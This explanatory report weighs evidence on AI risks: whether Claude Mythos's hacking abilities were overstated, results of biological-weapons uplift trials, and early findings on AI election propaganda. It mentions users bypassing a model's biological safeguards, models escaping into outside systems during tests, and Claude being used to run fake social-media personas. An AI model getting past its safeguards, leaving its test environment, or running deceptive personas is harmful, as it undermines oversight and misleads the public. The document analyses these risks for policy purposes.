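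Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, ran a test closer to Anthropic's. It gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and open models the same kind of tools that Mythos had and asked them to find vulnerabilities in the files containing the two flaws. None found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed out the exact function. *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated*, an essay by a security tester who reviewed the main sceptical arguments, describes this result and concludes that people citing AISLE often claimed much more than it had shown. Anthropic was also not the only party with a commercial interest, since the essay says that Schneier apparently advises AISLE.

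AISLE responds that nobody should use a small model on its own. Its system narrows the search first and checks the results afterwards, and since mid-2025 it has found more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders confirmed. AISLE later used that approach to rediscover the FreeBSD flaw with a cheap model, but did not claim to have done the same for the OpenBSD flaw. In comments on the same essay, Fort argued that the full system matches and sometimes beats Mythos at finding new flaws in well-tested software. His claim is about a product built by experts, so we can't infer from it what a criminal could do by typing a request into an open model.

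If Fort is right, Anthropic exaggerated how special Mythos was, and withholding the model protected the public less than it seemed to. The marginal risk of Mythos, a term used for open-weight models, would be lower, but the total risk from AI would be higher because attackers could already have built something similar. Headlines such as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* can give the impression that the threat is smaller, though the article does say that Mythos may still have had an edge in building exploits.

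### Where Mythos did have an edge

Sceptics also argued that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, did about as well as Mythos on most benchmarks. AISI's results showed that this was true for attacks on simulated networks. But Anthropic's central claim was about finding and exploiting flaws in code, which few of the benchmarks measured.

Two tests comparing Mythos with GPT-5.5 favoured Mythos, according to *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated*. The security company XBOW found Mythos substantially better at identifying flaws in websites when both models had to reason from the source code. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the JavaScript engine behind Chrome, Mythos took full control with 16 to 18 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 with one or two. Both groups of testers noted that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper, and XBOW thought it the better choice for most purposes.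 By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra had overtaken Mythos on ExploitBench.

Mythos's results on real software were mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that transfers data for a vast number of other programs, expected Mythos to produce a long list of flaws. It found one, of low severity, and he called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Firefox's developers, however, fixed 423 security flaws in April, more than they had fixed in the previous 15 months, and Mythos had found 271 of them. A browser is far larger than curl and gives attackers many more ways in, and other AI tools had already searched curl. Stenberg's result is good evidence that Mythos doesn't find serious flaws wherever it looks, but poor evidence about large, complex software, which is where most organisations have their problems.

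### What security practitioners thought

The specialists whom Reuters interviewed in May mostly accepted that the model was an advance but doubted that it would quickly let criminals do things they couldn't do before. Isaac Evans, Semgrep's founder, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought that governments' reactions went beyond what was known about its real-world effects. His company's experiment had shown Mythos succeeding where older models failed, but he disputed that greater capability necessarily meant greater harm.

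A vulnerability researcher with early access told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was checking them, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. The researcher also said Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which makes it easier for novices to use. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, said some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour and most threats didn't rely on AI at all.

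These practitioners see real attacks, which gives their view some weight, although several work for companies that sell security products. Their argument also described the situation at the time, and Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected the technical obstacles to using Mythos well to disappear "pretty quickly". On 11 May, nine days before the article appeared, Google had announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. Mythos was still restricted, so the group most likely used another AI model. The case supports the practitioners' view that Mythos was not unique, but it offers little reassurance about the threat.

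### The race between exploiting and patching

Whether faster discovery helps attackers or defenders depends on what happens after someone finds a flaw. When a software company releases a patch, two groups start work. Its customers have to install the patch, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the company changed, then build an exploit for anyone who hasn't updated. Let *P* be the number of days a customer takes to install the patch and *E* the number of days an attacker takes to build the exploit. The customer is then exposed for

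$$\max(0,\ P - E)$$

days. With invented figures, the race might go like this:

| Invented figures | Exploit ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Day 30 | Day 45 | 15 |
| AI speeds up the attacker only | Day 2 | Day 45 | 43 |
| The customer patches about twice as fast | Day 2 | Day 22 | 20 |
| The customer patches within a day | Day 2 | Day 1 | 0 |

Even a customer who halves the patching time is exposed for longer than before. To get back to 15 days of exposure, the customer would have to install the patch by day 17. The NCSC now wants organisations to update internet-facing systems within hours, for the reason shown in the last row.

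With a zero-day, by contrast, the period of danger starts when an attacker finds the flaw and ends when the victim installs a fix. Defenders gain by finding flaws first, but how much they gain depends on how many flaws there are. If a program contains 1,000 serious flaws and its developers fix 300, an attacker who finds ten of the original flaws at random will see about three of them already fixed. If the program contains 100,000, the same 300 repairs will probably include none of the attacker's ten. Nobody knows which case is closer to that of an operating system. A well-tested program like curl may have few easy flaws left, while the burst of repairs in Firefox suggests that it still had plenty.

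### Does the defender have the advantage?

The NCSC argued in its November 2026 annual review that a "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own or run the systems under attack, Martin reported. Defenders can install monitoring, change the set-up and decide what counts as normal behaviour, and an intruder can do none of this beforehand. The agency added that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment and discipline.

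Carlini and colleagues made a similar prediction but expected it to take longer. They compared Mythos to fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to make it crash. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but developers now routinely use them to secure open-source software. Anthropic expected language models to eventually become a standard security tool too, but warned that attackers might gain in the short term if AI companies released models carelessly. In April, Schneier thought defenders were already ahead, because an AI can find a flaw and fix it more easily than it can find one and build an attack. He expected that lead to shrink, and the exploit results for Mythos suggest that it was already shrinking when he wrote.

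The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer gave a different reason for doubting the attacker's advantage in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), an article about Russian operations against Ukraine. He argued that attackers need more than access to a system. They also want to act fast, do a lot of damage and control the effects, but more of one usually means less of the others. A rushed operation tends to do little or to spread further than intended. The article predates models like Mythos, and AI clearly relaxes the limit on speed. It has done less for control so far, judging by the models that ended up in outside systems during tests. Maschmeyer's argument applies best to states with precise political aims. It is less reassuring for hospitals facing ransomware gangs, which need much less control.

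The NCSC's argument also has a gap, because owning a system helps only those with the staff and money to change it. Richard Horne, its chief executive, said that organisations had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades, in some cases by running systems that their makers no longer support. Many of those systems will never be patched. Schneier and Lie noted that models do best on popular software that resembles their training data, and that the Glasswing partners make that software. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software get less attention, but an attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the expertise that the model lacks.

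### Finding outruns fixing

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities entered the public record between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

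The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% while the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. If AI were mostly finding obscure bugs that nobody would bother to use, that share should have fallen.

That seems to conflict with the NCSC's statement in early November that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries. Both can be true if attackers are using a wider range of flaws against about the same number of victims. A gang that breaks into 100 companies a year, using ten flaws one year and twenty the next, has doubled the number of flaws exploited but not the number of victims. Exploitation also takes time to come to light, so both figures for late 2026 may still rise.

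A large number of patches makes less work for customers than it might seem, because Microsoft bundles hundreds of fixes into one update, which a company installs as a whole. The burden falls more on the people who write the fixes, especially the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. In May, The Record reported that the NCSC was telling organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", but many of those patches have yet to be written.

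Only about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic's AI has found and Anthropic has reported to maintainers are marked as fixed in the company's public ledger. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If fixing the 217 took seven months, fixing the rest at the same pace would take about 13 years.

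But the ledger must leave out many of the fixes that partners make to their own products. In April, Firefox's developers alone fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, more than the ledger's entire total in November. Most likely, well-funded companies are fixing what Mythos finds, while much of the open-source world isn't keeping up. Those companies are exposed to the backlog too, because they build their products on open-source components. Anthropic also promised to publish details of each flaw within 135 days of telling the maintainer, and an unfixed flaw becomes more dangerous once attackers can read about it.

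### Britain's own experiment

British officials have tried using frontier models to find security flaws in the government's own systems. The NCSC planned Project DROMOS as a four-week pilot, then extended it to live government networks, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities", as Martin reported. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* appears to describe the same pilot, without using the name. In its account, teams from nine organisations met weekly to scan code that the government had already published.

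The teams recorded 407 findings, though some were already known and covered by other protections. They spent £13,000 on using the models, or about £32 per finding, but that excludes the time staff spent checking the results, which probably cost far more. One flaw would have let an outsider run their own code on systems that help maintain an important digital service by posting a specially written comment on a public page. The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

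The teams concluded that the design of the system mattered more than the choice of model, which is close to what AISLE had argued. They got the best results by giving models narrow tasks in a sequence, with one model checking another's work and a person reviewing anything important. They also wrote that "Finding isn’t the same as fixing". The government could fix its critical flaws within the pilot because it had only a few hundred findings and its own staff to deal with them. A volunteer with a day job and many reports to handle would find this much harder. The next stage, in which the government also plans to scan private code, will be harder. It has set aside £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the wider economy.

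### Eight months later

| Who | What they expected in spring 2026 | How it looked in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | A rough transition in which attackers might gain first, then a lasting gain for defenders | Discovery and patching at record levels, a large backlog, and no way yet to judge the long run |
| Schneier | A sea change in hacking ability, at some point between the previous autumn and the next | About right: the Astra models beat AISI's hardest range |
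| Practitioners quoted by Reuters | No immediate jump in what criminals could do | Right through the summer, less certain since the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks from September |
| Fort | A well-designed system would matter more than access to one special model | Supported for finding flaws, but Mythos was well ahead at exploiting them until newer models arrived |

Hacking ability had jumped, as Anthropic said, but the sceptics were right that Mythos would not set off a wave of attacks within weeks. Much of the dispute came from treating a jump in ability and an imminent wave of attacks as the same claim. The weakest parts of the alarm were the idea that one company's model was uniquely dangerous and the story about classified systems, which was repeated far more widely than the evidence justified.

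The warning could still have been right despite the quiet summer, because a warning that leads people to fix flaws reduces the harm it predicted. Glasswing probably prevented some attacks on products such as Firefox, but with so many of the reported open-source flaws still unfixed, it can't explain most of the calm. A simpler explanation is that criminals had little reason to change their methods because stolen passwords and old flaws were working well enough.

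Restricting the model still looks sensible given what Anthropic knew in April. If the danger had turned out to be small, the main harm would have been a few months' delay for customers, most of whom had cheaper models that suited them better. But nobody could have taken the exploits back if Anthropic had released the model and the danger had been large. The restriction gained less time than Anthropic might have hoped, since GPT-5.5 was soon about as good at attacking networks.

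## How strong is the evidence that AI raises the risk of biological weapons?

Researchers can't safely test a biological attack from start to finish, so they test parts of the process and infer the rest. In tests done on a computer, AI greatly improves people's answers to biology questions, but in the largest laboratory trial it helped novices only a little, if at all. How worrying these results are depends on what currently stops would-be attackers.

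### The stages of an attack

In 2023 a White House executive order called for tests of whether AI could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). Such tests usually start from a chain of stages in which someone has to intend harm, plan an attack, acquire materials, produce the agent (a germ or toxin) and release it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study for Amazon, uses a longer chain in which the attacker also has to prepare the agent for a delivery device and get past security.

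Because an attacker has to get through every stage, the chance of success for someone who already intends harm is a product:

$$P = p_{\text{plan}} \times p_{\text{acquire}} \times p_{\text{produce}} \times p_{\text{release}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that these chances are 40%, 30%, 2% and 20%, so the attacker succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts. A chatbot that made every plan perfect would raise that to about once in 800, while one that improved the chance of production from 2% to 20% would make it about once in 200. If production is the hardest stage, a test of written plans therefore misses most of the risk a chatbot could add. Better plans would add more risk if production is easier than people think.

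The hardest stage also differs between attackers. Chan and colleagues expect lone novices to get information and help with problems from AI, but still struggle with the physical work. People with some university biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Groups can pool their skills. States probably gain the least proportionally because they already have specialists, though a small improvement to a large programme could matter more than a large improvement to an amateur's. Insiders are a separate problem because they already have access to laboratories. For example, the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

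There is little public evidence about users' intent. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had bypassed its biological safeguards. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm.

### Why tacit knowledge is the disputed step

Most of the argument is about production, and particularly about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Sceptics think the need for this skill protects the public from anyone who has only a chatbot. They can point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, whose attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody. The cult later killed people with a nerve agent instead.

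Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, they write, but diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

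American students earned about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. Many people can therefore learn laboratory work, but most of these graduates had teachers and colleagues to correct their mistakes. The central question is whether basic skills are enough to make a biological weapon, and the most direct evidence would be a demonstration that nobody should carry out or publish.

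### Trials of written plans

The early trials involved no laboratory work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which 15 teams played attackers and wrote plans. The think tank RAND randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts rated how viable the plans were, and the two sets did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models available "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Those models dated from summer 2023, and the public versions used in the exercise sometimes refused to help. With so few teams, RAND could also have detected only a large effect.

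OpenAI published a trial with 100 people the same month. Half had doctorates in biology and half were students, and some in each group could use a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both trials are out of date, since they tested models that are now several generations old.

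Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 had larger consequences. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The control group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Those written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's, and those written with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to Gupta and colleagues' summary of earlier studies. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said Opus 4 had done significantly better than both Google search and earlier models.

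A ratio like this doesn't show whether the better plans would have worked. In an Anthropic trial earlier that year, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In a group of eight to ten, one or two unusually able people can also shift the average a lot.

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain biological weapons and use them (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was such a model, but applied the safeguards because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that possibility. The decision is therefore evidence of Anthropic's uncertainty and does not prove that Opus 4 was dangerous.

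### Tests of knowledge

Tests of knowledge gave the most striking results. Virologists wrote the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure practical knowledge, such as how to work out why an experiment has failed, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Chan and colleagues report that the best model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of those experts, according to the non-profit METR (2026).

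The experts, who run virology experiments for a living, got fewer than a quarter of the answers right on this test, so a high score can't be necessary for laboratory work, and there is no reason to think it is sufficient.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar results with its own questions. The best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on questions about fixing failed experiments, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI also asked people without a science background to write a laboratory protocol, which is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9).

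Multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the probability by less than that. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, about 54% of the AI group would have done so, which is 2.7 times the share. This is still a large gain, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written protocols were workable.

AISI says novices in its internal studies have also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But AISI hasn't published figures for a control group, so outsiders can't tell how many would have succeeded without AI. More motivated or skilled participants may also have used AI more, which could explain why heavier users did better.

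### The laboratory trial

The best public evidence on hands-on work comes from a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. A randomly chosen group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teacher.

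Using a harmless virus, the participants attempted five tasks that resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks completed: experts' and forecasters' prediction | 27% | 12% |
| Core tasks completed: actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully (one of the core tasks) | 68.8% | 55.3% |

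Neither of the actual differences was statistically significant. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

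So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but poor evidence that they made no difference.

The trial also differed from a real attempt, which would be harder in some ways and easier in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. But an attacker could study at night, take longer than eight weeks and get better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong.

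### Why the results differ

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based work, found that novices scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test with the internet and 27.7% with AI. If the questions were comparable, AI raised their score above the virologists' 22.1%. But a higher score doesn't mean they could run an experiment as well as a virologist.

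Exam questions are already well posed, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice a problem and describe it before a chatbot can help. Novices are also bad at spotting wrong answers, and an error that would lose one mark on an exam can waste a week in an experiment. Some skills are easier to learn by watching and copying someone than by reading. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

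The trial gives reasons to doubt that a lack of hands-on skill was the whole problem. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although experts had expected this task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. People struggled more with assembling DNA, which begins with a puzzle that can be solved on a computer.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks to examine what went wrong with the DNA work. In the original analysis, 12 of the 56 people who requested the right materials succeeded, a rate of 21%. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41%. The models often gave bad advice, but better advice alone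 might not have brought everyone else up to 41%, because the 29 may have been more capable than the rest.

### What newer models add

Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find a larger benefit, but it is hard to predict how much larger, because people would still have to do the physical work even without the bad advice. The METR researcher who helped run the trial proposes repeating such studies about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new frontier models during it.

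The 2026 trials of written plans had mixed results. Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model with 527 people, of whom 139 planned a biological attack while playing a lone attacker with $7,500. These 139 had taken at least one college biology course but had not finished a biology degree. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI found no "material" uplift for biological weapons, but they did find it for radiological weapons. Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model.

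Amazon set a high bar for calling AI's benefit "material". AI had to improve a score by a statistically significant amount, at least a tenth of the scale, both when people started from nothing and when they revised an existing plan. The experts rated the AI's instruction as good as a specialist teacher's in 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans, yet graders put the chance that such a plan would cause mass casualties at only 2.6%. They were judging plans that nobody carried out.

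Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview found a larger benefit from AI, but its participants were trained biologists. On a scenario about a catastrophic biological attack, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it. The difference was significant, though the trial had only 33 participants and no plan was fully workable. The result fits Chan and colleagues' view that people who can judge a model's answers gain more from it. It also means that trials of novices could miss the people AI helps most. METR warns that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run.

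Automation might eventually reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. In one set of tests that Chan and colleagues review, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. Few amateurs own such a robot, so for now such automation probably helps well-equipped groups more than lone attackers.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

Chatbots mostly help people with things that experts already know how to do, so the worry is that more people could make a known biological agent. Developers train biological design tools on protein or DNA data instead of ordinary text. These tools can propose new molecules or genetic sequences, which raises the concern that skilled people could use them to make a more harmful agent.

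The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the main official review of biological design tools, judged that these tools could help design fairly simple things such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch. It described the models as limited in their ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease, and found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks. It favored an "if-then" approach over blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Under this approach, officials watch for particular developments, such as new datasets that would make dangerous designs possible, and act if they appear.

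Six months later, researchers announced that they had used design tools to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the genomes worked. Chan and colleagues call this an important step from designing single molecules towards designing viable biological systems. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a pseudonymous blogger with an academic background in bacteriophages, disagrees. The researchers had given a model extra training on thousands of bacteriophage genomes, including many versions of the one they wanted, so in the blogger's view it mostly reproduced its training data.

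The objection to the word "novel" is fair, but a variant of a known virus can be dangerous without being very original. Chan and colleagues found no published case in which researchers had made and tested a new human pathogen designed by AI. Such a pathogen would have to infect people, spread between them and make them ill. Designing a working phage, which is a virus that infects bacteria, does not show that AI can design a virus to do any of this.

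Safeguards on design tools are patchy. The developers of one leading model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 advanced tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

### What the critics get right

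The oldest criticism of the evidence is that its baselines are weak. In 2023, students at MIT used chatbots to identify possible pandemic pathogens within an hour, but the exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether a search engine would have done as well. Later trials included comparison groups, but the right baseline keeps changing. An attacker in 2026 already has access to open-weight models, so a new model adds less risk than a comparison with an AI-free internet suggests.

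Secrecy is harder to fix. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that compared companies' model reports with a standard for describing chemical and biological tests and found that none met it in full. AISI also withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check how hard those tasks were.

Critics also object that companies treat written answers as a proxy for laboratory skill, and Hong and colleagues' trial largely supports this objection. METR reports that the trial led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

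High estimates of the biological threat predate concern about AI. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg argued that American officials and commentators had systematically exaggerated the danger, in part by crediting terrorists with abilities that no group had shown. No terrorist has carried out a mass-casualty biological attack in the two decades since. If the yearly chance of such an attack were 10%, there would be only a 12% chance of seeing none in twenty years, so the record is evidence against an estimate that high. But if the yearly chance were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 82%, so we can't use the record to distinguish a 1% risk from a far smaller one.

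### The case for precaution

People who favour precaution can accept most of these criticisms and still want safeguards, because a severe pandemic could kill millions. Their argument rests on expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The expected number of extra deaths a year from AI is

$$E = p \times (u - 1) \times L$$

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack without AI, *u* is the factor by which AI multiplies that chance, and *L* is the number of deaths. Suppose *L* is 10 million and *u* is 1.4, which is Hong and colleagues' estimate for a single laboratory task and is used here only as an illustration. Suppose also that safeguards would cost £30 million a year and prevent half of the extra deaths, and that the government values preventing a death at £2 million. The table shows the results if *p* is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

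| Yearly chance without AI (invented) | Extra deaths expected per year | Yearly value of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 | £4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | £40 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400 | £400 million |

The safeguards cost more than they are worth in the top row, just pay for themselves in the middle row and are worth far more than they cost in the bottom row. Someone who thinks the three rows are equally likely should expect 148 extra deaths a year, far more than the middle estimate, because the highest estimate accounts for most of the average. The safeguards would then be worth £148 million. Someone who gives the rows probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% should expect about 11 extra deaths a year, and the safeguards would then cost more than they are worth.

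Better uplift trials would resolve only part of the uncertainty. If *u* were 2.62, the top of Hong and colleagues' range, every figure in the table would be about four times as high. The uncertainty about *p* changes the result by a factor of a hundred, and no chatbot trial measures *p*. People who agree about every study of AI and biology can therefore still disagree about whether to act.

This reasoning can also justify almost anything, because someone can always imagine a larger loss. It is more useful for comparing particular precautions, including their drawbacks. Strict filters on chatbots, for example, can block legitimate scientists. Checks on synthetic DNA orders work whether the customer used a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook. In November 2026 the White House told everyone who receives federal funding for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that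 check both the customer and the sequence. Many screening systems look for similarity to known threats, however, so they might miss a dangerous sequence from a design tool if it looks unfamiliar. The policy also doesn't cover buyers who receive no federal money.

Precautions matter more before releasing an open-weight model than a closed one, because nobody can tighten an open-weight model's safeguards once people have downloaded it. METR's researcher thinks a company can reasonably release a closed model before a long trial has finished, provided misuse is unlikely, because it can tighten the safeguards if the results are bad.

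## Did AI propaganda disrupt elections as predicted?

Nobody has shown that AI-made propaganda decided a national election, either in 2024, when many people expected it to, or in the two years since. AI has made fake articles, voices and videos much cheaper to produce. But most of the campaigns that investigators have caught reached only small audiences, and researchers have no good way to measure how such material affects the people who see it.

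States and hired companies already run influence operations, and investigators catch some of them. Researchers can therefore study real cases, whereas for biological weapons they have to simulate an attack.

### From making a message to changing a result

To change an election result, the people behind an influence operation have to produce material and distribute it through fake accounts, websites or advertisements. They then have to reach real voters and persuade enough of them in the right places.

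AI helps propagandists most by making content cheaper to produce. In January 2023, researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory forecast that language models would make influence operations cheaper and easier to scale up. OpenAI's summary adds that lower costs could bring in new actors and help propagandists for hire. AI also helps a little with distribution, because a model can invent a journalist's life story or run a hundred accounts. But it can't give voters more time to read, and Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, that attention is the main bottleneck.

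The number of votes that a propaganda site changes in a month is roughly

$$V = n \times r \times v$$

where *n* is the number of articles, *r* is the number of people who read each one, and *v* is the chance that reading one changes a vote. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site publishes 100 articles, each with 200 readers, and that one reading in 1,000 changes a vote. The site changes 20 votes. With AI it can publish 10,000 articles for the same money. If each still found 200 readers, the site would change 2,000 votes. But if its audience stays the same size, each article gets two readers and the site still changes 20 votes. Even 2,000 would not overturn a lead of 10,000 votes, which would take just over 5,000 people switching sides.

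### How far a campaign spreads

Investigators can rarely observe whether propaganda persuades people, so they usually measure how far it spreads. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, gave them a common measure in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), which sorts influence operations into six categories by how far their message travels from where they planted it.

| Category | How far the message gets | Nimmo's example |
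|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and was dead within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading | A pro-China spam network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before newspapers covered it |
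| Four | Mainstream media | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures | WikiLeaks hosting emails that Russian military intelligence stole from US Democrats in 2016 |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | The resignation of the Democratic Party's chair over those emails |

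Nimmo's scale measures an operation's potential impact, which may differ from its actual effect. For example, a politician may repeat a false story in a debate and lose the argument. Nimmo based the scale on how far an operation spreads because the alternatives are worse. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, but that number doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. In 2016 the same company secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first thought the operation had succeeded, but later realised that he couldn't tell without knowing what the Russians had wanted.

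The scale also works badly for campaigns that do not try to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* gives the example of a business that Anthropic caught in 2025, which used Claude to run fake social media personas for paying clients. Anthropic wrote that investigators needed new ways to evaluate such operations, which work by building relationships and joining communities. A persona that spends a year befriending forty local activists might have considerable influence and still be rated Category One.

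### The warnings

OpenAI gave one of the first prominent warnings about AI propaganda. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but published only a small version because people might use the full one to produce misleading news, spam or abuse. It released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse, and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm. OpenAI had described a possible use of the model but had not predicted that it would swing elections.

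Similar fears returned before the 2020 US election and again in 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, a much stronger model that people could run themselves. Sayash Kapoor, who led the study of marginal risk in open models, and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan trace this history in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They knew of no large-scale voter persuasion attributed to LLaMA or other language models.

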